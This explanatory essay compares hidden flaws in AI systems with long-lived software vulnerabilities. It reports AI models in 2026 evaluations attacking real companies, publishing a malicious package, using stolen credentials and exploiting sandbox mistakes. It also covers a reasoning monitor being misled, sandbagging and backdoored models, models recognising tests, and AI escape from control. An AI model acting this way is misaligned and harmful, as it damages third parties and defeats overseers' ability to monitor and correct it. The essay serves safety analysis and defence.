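The 138 problems weren't a random sample, so 59.4 percent is probably too high for the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4 percent of the 500 would be flawed. OpenAI selected problems that a model often failed, so the audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept wrong answers, which a model tends to pass.

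OpenAI found a second sign of trouble when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes, which it had presumably seen in training. The flawed tests and the leaked knowledge partly hid each other, because a model that remembered the original fix could pass even an unfair test.

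These flaws were in the benchmark for 18 months before OpenAI published the audit, and some must be older, because the tests came from the original software projects. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30 percent of 731 tasks.

Some testing errors are much simpler. In May 2025, Anthropic published wrong figures for one test in its documentation for two Claude 4 models. It published the correct figures elsewhere on 5 August and corrected the original document on 2 September (Anthropic, 2025).

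### A sealed test with an open connection

A fault in a test can also do damage outside the test. Anthropic measures how well its models can break into computers by giving them fictional targets. In some tests built by a partner company, Irregular, the model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which AI models broke into real systems during evaluations. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public collection. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used login details stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.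 An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

The earliest of these breaches was in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't begin searching its records until 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic had identified all three by the next day and announced them on 30 July. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection before the search, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks either.

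That search covered about 141,000 test runs but missed another set that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth breach while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The breach dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It was disclosed on 9 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. In its September assessment, the company reports that this search found all four known breaches again and no others as severe. That is somewhat reassuring, but a search with only a 50 percent chance of finding each such breach would still find all four about 6 percent of the time. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

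The same assessment changed the explanation for the breaches. In July, Anthropic had described them as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, which had treated the real internet as part of a simulation. But when researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that its pre-release checks had given no warning of problems this severe.

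There was one fault in the testing setup and another in the models. Anthropic examined its models and training data back to the Claude 4 series but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. A new monitor that reads a model's reasoning would also have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning misled the monitor just as it had misled Anthropic in July.

### Why nobody can calculate an average

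| Fault | Present from | Found | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo's ring weakness | Unknown, during training | By December 2022 | Around the end of 2022 |
| Reward code that could read reasoning | Unknown, perhaps around the start of 2026 | Unknown | 7 April 2026 |
| Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 or earlier | Unknown, by February 2026 | 23 February 2026 |
| Open internet connection in Anthropic's tests | January 2026 or earlier | 23–24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
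| The breach that the first search missed | January 2026 | August 2026 | 9 September 2026 |

Only the last row describes a single event whose start and discovery are both known to the month, and it took about seven months to find. For the others, the time to detection can be given only as a range, if at all. The last two rows also share a cause, so they aren't independent. Even if every date were known, the average would reflect which faults developers chose to publish. Anthropic appears so often here partly because it reports its mistakes in detail, so its frequency in the table doesn't mean that it makes more mistakes than its competitors.

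No public catalogue of AI flaws appears to record when each one was introduced. Incident databases come closest. The OECD runs a monitor that classifies events involving AI as incidents or hazards. Its entry on the Anthropic breaches, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has an AI-written summary that dates the events to between April and July, but the entry is from 1 September, before Anthropic disclosed the January breach. These databases record when harm happened or became possible, so they are unlikely to include flaws that haven't yet caused trouble, which are the ones a study of latency most needs.

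The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities doesn't give introduction dates either, but researchers could get them from the public history of the code. AI developers presumably keep similar records of changes to their training code and tests, but outsiders usually can't see them. The records can be precise when the fault is in ordinary software. Anthropic reports that on 26 March 2026 it changed Claude Code, its programming tool, to clear old reasoning once from idle sessions. A bug made the program clear it again at every later turn, which made the model seem forgetful. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, so its code lifetime was 15 days.

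## Arguments over whether the software record applies to AI

The dates of most faults in working AI systems are unknown, so anyone asking how much is still hidden in those systems has to argue partly from software. The pessimistic version of that argument has five steps:

1. Programs that many experts had checked still contained serious flaws, some of them for more than 20 years.
2. AI models are harder to read than programs.
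3. So if people search a model and find nothing, that is weak evidence that it has no serious flaw.
4. The first serious failure of a very capable model might be impossible to undo.
5. So developers can't rely on finding the flaw afterwards and fixing it, as they do with software.

The first step is true but easy to overstate. The flaws in OpenSSL's heartbeat code and FreeBSD's file-sharing server survived for years in public code, but few people seem to have read that code with attacks in mind. These cases are a good reason not to trust code just because it is old and popular, but they are weaker evidence about a model that auditors have deliberately searched.

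How weak a clean search is depends on its recall. If *p* is the chance that a model has a serious flaw before the search and *r* is the chance that the search would find it, then

chance of a flaw after a clean search = *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*)

Suppose *p*, the chance of a flaw before the search, is 50 percent. The best outside tool in the AuditBench experiments found 58 percent of the planted behaviours. At that recall, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw to 30 percent. The same tool found 31 percent in models trained on example conversations, and at that recall the chance is still 41 percent. A search with 95 percent recall would lower it to 5 percent, which few people would call weak evidence. The recall figures for AI models come from planted behaviours, so nobody knows which of these recall rates is closest to the rate for natural ones.

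### The case for the comparison

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of research on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), has long compared alignment with computer security. He explains why in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue. Coral, a security professional, asks a philanthropist to imagine a program that takes 1,000 bytes of input and misbehaves on 10^100 of the roughly 10^2400 possible inputs. Someone trying a billion random inputs per second would not hit one of these before the end of the universe, but an attacker who understands the program might construct one.

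Coral then says that the optimisation matters more than the adversary, because anything that systematically selects for unusual states will find weaknesses that would not turn up by chance, whether or not it wants to do harm. Yudkowsky's *AI safety mindset* (2017) applies this to AI systems that may be smarter than people and may find unforeseen ways to achieve whatever they are optimising for. On this view, a flaw can be dangerous even if no hacker is looking for it, because the AI system's own search for solutions may lead to it.

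Some recent evidence fits this. According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic reviewed its internal tests after the 2026 breaches and found that models had exploited several mistakes in the set-up of its sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model). None of these mistakes led to a breach of an outside system. The report gives no sign that the models were trying to do harm, and a model that is only trying to finish its task has reason to use any opening it finds.

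Coral's other lesson is to remove assumptions instead of blocking attacks one at a time. For example, storing only the output of a one-way function for each password keeps a system secure even if someone steals the password file, whereas encrypting the file works only if the key stays hidden. Yudkowsky argues similarly that developers of an AI system that can improve itself should make it stop after a set amount of improvement until a programmer has checked the result, instead of guessing how much it could improve overnight.

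Coral praises the developers of OpenBSD for treating any bug that could crash the system as a critical security hole, because a crash proves that they were wrong about how their code works. In 2026, an AI model found such a bug that had been in OpenBSD since 1998. This might not surprise Coral, who admits that people with the right mindset sometimes fail. But if even these developers missed it for 27 years, a good attitude is no substitute for search. The problem may be worse for a very new kind of system. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the follow-up dialogue, Coral says that the builder of a simple internet-connected system can look up the usual defences and reuse software that others have checked, but someone building something novel enough also has to invent the best practices.

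*Security Mindset*, by elspood, who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, reaches a similar conclusion. One of elspood's clients had a flaw that let visitors insert scripts into its web pages. Elspood reported the flaw every year, and each time the client added a filter for the latest attack instead of correcting how its pages handled text. KataGo's developers had a similar problem when they trained it against one ring strategy and it then lost to slightly different ones.

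After years of work, elspood found ways to make it impossible for programmers to introduce about 80 percent of web vulnerabilities, for example by denying them direct control of memory. These methods often limited what programmers could do, and elspood doubts that such limits would suit most AI research. elspood guesses that only a few substantial programs would go a year without anyone finding a flaw if finding one earned a million dollars. If software is still this vulnerable after decades, elspood argues, nobody should expect alignment to go well by default.

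### The case against it

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe from AI at around 5 percent, rejects the comparison in *My Objections to "We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He says that machine learning is unlike other fields and that intuitions from them mislead people about it. For instance, swapping two neighbouring layers of a language model does little harm, but swapping two steps of an encryption procedure usually ruins it.

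That example shows that models tolerate random damage, which is reassuring about accidents. It is less relevant to hidden flaws, because a system can be robust in general and still fail badly on rare inputs. KataGo, for example, was stronger than any human but lost almost every game against an opponent that had learned the ring strategy.

Pope's main objection is that alignment usually has no adversary. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training process doesn't adapt to defeat its developers, so a technique that produces an AI with good values 99 percent of the time will keep doing so. Pope accepts that users attack models after release and that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary. He thinks researchers should aim to avoid creating such an AI, since it is probably impossible to make a method that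 withstands every hostile intelligence.

This is a strong reply to the claim that all alignment research needs the methods of computer security. It does less to show that a search that finds nothing is good evidence that a model has no hidden flaws. If a technique fails once in 100 times, somebody still has to identify the bad model, which might behave well while people are checking it.

Pope and Nora Belrose developed the optimistic case in an essay called "AI is easy to control". Byrnes (2023), who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk that AI causes human extinction at about 1 percent. Pope and Belrose argue, in part, that AI models are "white boxes", because developers have access to everything inside them. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there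 is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding them.

Pope replied that Soares had misread the argument, which had almost nothing to do with understanding. Training calculates how changing each weight would affect the result and adjusts them all accordingly. The argument was that this direct access to the weights gives developers more control than rewarding or punishing a system from outside, even if they have no idea how it works internally.

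If Pope is right, it matters less that models are hard to read, because developers can correct a model without reading it. But training can correct only behavior that appears during training, which is probably why the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* survived it. Direct access to the weights therefore helps more with faults that developers can provoke than with hidden ones.

The two sides also disagree about whether a model will adopt human values. Pope says human values are easy for a model to learn and act on, so a model would be aligned before it became capable enough to destroy civilisation. Soares thinks a model will easily work out what people want but won't care about it by default. The software record contains no evidence on this question, because ordinary programs have nothing that corresponds to caring.

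Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. This criticism is fair for any argument that rests on software alone, but some points now have direct evidence from AI models, which does not depend on the comparison with software. Researchers have used 250 documents to plant backdoors in models, and a skilled team of auditors has failed to tell sandbagging models from normal ones.

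### What searchers can do with a model

Auditors can copy a model, run it on the same input as often as they like, record every activation and train it further. These are large advantages over studying a person, but auditors can do most of the same things with an ordinary program. Andres Freund could copy xz Utils, restart the login server at will and record the processor's path through the code. After slow login attempts made him suspicious, he compared the path with the backdoor active and inactive, which helped him work out what its code was doing. Researchers can compare a model's activations in the same way, but they need a trigger to do so, just as Freund needed a way to switch the backdoor on.

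Retraining a model on examples of good behaviour can sometimes remove a flaw that nobody has found, whereas programmers can't fix an unknown bug this way. In one case, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer restored its full performance, even though auditors had struggled to identify the model as sandbagging.

A known fault is often harder to remove from a model than from conventional software. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code from a backdoor that a model has learned. Once people knew about the xz backdoor, they could identify the files that contained it and publish a version without them. A learned backdoor has no separate file to remove, and developers can go back to an earlier version of the model only if they know of one without the backdoor.

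Models also lack a full specification. Heartbleed broke a written rule, whereas Log4Shell came from a feature that worked as its developers intended. Much of what a language model does is more like Log4Shell, in that it breaks no written rule. Auditors could reasonably disagree, for example, about whether an answer that slightly favours one country is a flaw.

Developers also replace language models much faster than they rewrite operating systems, so a model may be retired before a flaw in it has been hidden for 20 years. This gives both attackers and honest searchers less time. But a new model can inherit the flaw if its developers reuse the same data or methods. The error that exposed reasoning to Anthropic's reward code affected three models before the company disclosed it.

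### Models that can tell they are being tested

A flaw in ordinary software does nothing until an accident or an attacker sets it off. A capable model might act on a bad goal without any outside prompting, and might behave well whenever its input looks like a test. Ordinary software can also hide from inspection in a crude way, as the xz backdoor did by staying inactive when it detected certain debugging tools. But somebody had to write that check, whereas a model could learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

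The effect on testing is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that a model would misbehave in a share *p* of real situations, that it recognises a share *q* of tests, and that it always behaves well in the ones it recognises. Then

share of tests that show misbehaviour = *p*(1 − *q*)

Only tests that the model doesn't recognise as tests are informative. After 10,000 clean tests, the rule of 3/*n* would normally give 95 percent confidence that *p* is below 0.03 percent.

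| Share of tests recognised | Informative tests out of 10,000 | Limit on *p* after a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Running more tests helps if the model recognises only some of them, but not if it recognises them all. The calculation also assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real use. In practice *q* is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

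Critics of Belrose and Pope expect the models that matter most to recognize simulations nearly every time. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argues that if an AI is smart enough and already wants something different, developers who don't understand how it thinks can't convince it that a simulation is the real world. Soares agrees and suggests that people imagine themselves in the AI's position and work out how they would tell the difference.

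The models that Anthropic tested in 2026 were not that good at telling whether they were in a test. According to Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that it was on the open internet, then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. The internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, which is the reverse of what auditors fear most. These are single incidents, so they can't show how often either happens. They do suggest that a realistic test could still mislead a model of that generation, and that harm can result whether a model mistakes a real situation for a test or a test for a real situation.

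### Whether there would be a second chance

Most of the old software flaws in the record did limited damage before developers fixed them. As far as anyone knows, nobody used the xz backdoor. Attackers did use Log4Shell on a large scale, but organisations could install the fix and keep operating. TJX suffered one of the largest data breaches in history and paid millions of dollars in fines, but its share price quickly recovered, according to elspood. Customers often bear much of the cost of a breach, elspood adds, so companies have less reason to prevent one.

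A former consultant, commenting on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, thinks companies may be right not to demand perfect security. A firm that loses a small and fairly steady amount to fraud each year can treat it as a cost of doing business, and would be in trouble only if the losses grew a hundredfold. But Schneier argues in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* that defences usually develop after attacks, which is tolerable only while people survive the attacks. He is writing about technology in general, including biotechnology, and fears that a small group could eventually do irreversible harm to humanity.

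Failures of AI models have so far been recoverable, and in one way they are easier to contain than software flaws. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from every user at once, whereas a corrected version of Linux has to reach each machine separately. Models with published weights can't be withdrawn this way because copies stay in circulation, as the container images with the xz backdoor did. Even when someone finds a fault, nobody may have time to fix it. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects efforts to secure open-source software to fail if they focus on finding and disclosing flaws and ignore whether projects can respond.

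The main dispute is about much more capable systems. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humanity at almost every mental task. They describe a gap between the time before such AI could kill everyone or resist correction and the time after. Researchers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try", according to a passage Adler quotes in a review of the book.

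Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, is less certain than Belrose and Pope. He points out that a plan to detect failed alignment early and switch the system off before it can escape would have to work the first time. He is torn because he feels it should be possible to add some robustness this way, but he wouldn't want to bet on it when so much is at stake. He considers even a 1 or 2 percent chance of extinction far too high to accept. By that standard, the question would still matter even if Belrose and Pope's optimistic-sounding estimate of 1 percent were right.

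The argument depends largely on whether weaker AI systems fail first in ways that resemble the later danger. Pope expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, which would give developers many chances to learn from small failures. Soares compares a theory of how AI systems think to Newton's mechanics, which passed every ordinary test and then failed at very high energies. Similarly, practice on weaker systems might not reveal a flaw that stays dormant until a system is powerful enough to act on it. The repairs to KataGo, a Go-playing AI, are a mild example of how a lesson can fail to carry over, but its developers could keep trying because losing a game of Go does no harm.

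Hardly any software flaws could have killed everyone, so the fact that none has is poor evidence about whether an AI failure could be irreversible. Someone can accept all of the software record's evidence about hidden flaws and still reject the last two steps of the argument.

### Limiting what an unknown flaw can reach

If searches always miss something, developers can also try to limit the harm from the flaws they miss. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic applied this idea to software in 2026. The company argued that hunting for individual vulnerabilities never guarantees security. Shrinking the part of a program that outsiders can reach reduces the risk from every unknown flaw in the closed-off code, including any that attackers are already using.

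Anthropic had Claude examine 25 large open-source projects with more than five million lines of code in total. Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 concerned security. It looked for unneeded features that were on by default, settings that weakened security when combined, and complicated code that ran before any security check, and found almost 500 problems. In all 11 projects meant only for logged-in users, people who hadn't logged in could reach code that should have been off limits to them.

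One of the problems was 21 years old. One setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate, and another was supposed to delay that check. Using both turned the check off, and the program gave no warning.

Anyone who connected to an OpenSSH server could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code for a new type of digital signature. The feature was off by default, but the server processed the signature before checking whether the feature was on. OpenSSH's developers changed this in version 10.6. After that, people had to log in to reach about 20 percent of the code (presumably 20 percent of what anyone could reach before). The change was worthwhile whether or not anyone had found a flaw in the experimental code.

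Earlier cases support the approach. Servers with the heartbeat extension turned off were safe from Heartbleed, and Arch Linux's SSH server was safe from the xz backdoor because it didn't load the compression library. But the approach can't protect code that has to process untrusted input. A firewall must examine packets from the internet, so nobody could have isolated the flawed Netfilter code from them.

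For AI, the closest equivalent is to restrict what a model can do, regardless of what it may want or misunderstand. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic now requires its testing partners to keep cyber tests offline by default, check the isolation before each test, define exactly what a model may access and monitor its actions continuously. The company also has a system that can block a model's action, end the task and alert a person. Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends a similar principle, that an AI system should use only methods its operator has approved, rather than any method the operator hasn't forbidden. This reduces the danger if the operator is too slow to object.

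Restricting an AI model can take away abilities that people want, unlike removing 4,500 unused lines of code. Much of an AI agent's value comes from being able to browse the internet, run programs and send messages. Developers also can't easily block part of a language model's input, because nearly any text may be a legitimate request. Even a model that can only produce text can do harm, for example when a programmer copies faulty code from its answers.

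A sandbox that isolates an AI model depends on an operating system and on the programs that divide one computer into several isolated ones, and these can contain old flaws like any other code. A model that can find old flaws in OpenBSD might also find one in its own sandbox. Anthropic now has unreleased models search for escape routes before anyone relies on the isolation, but nobody knows what fraction of the escape routes these searches find.
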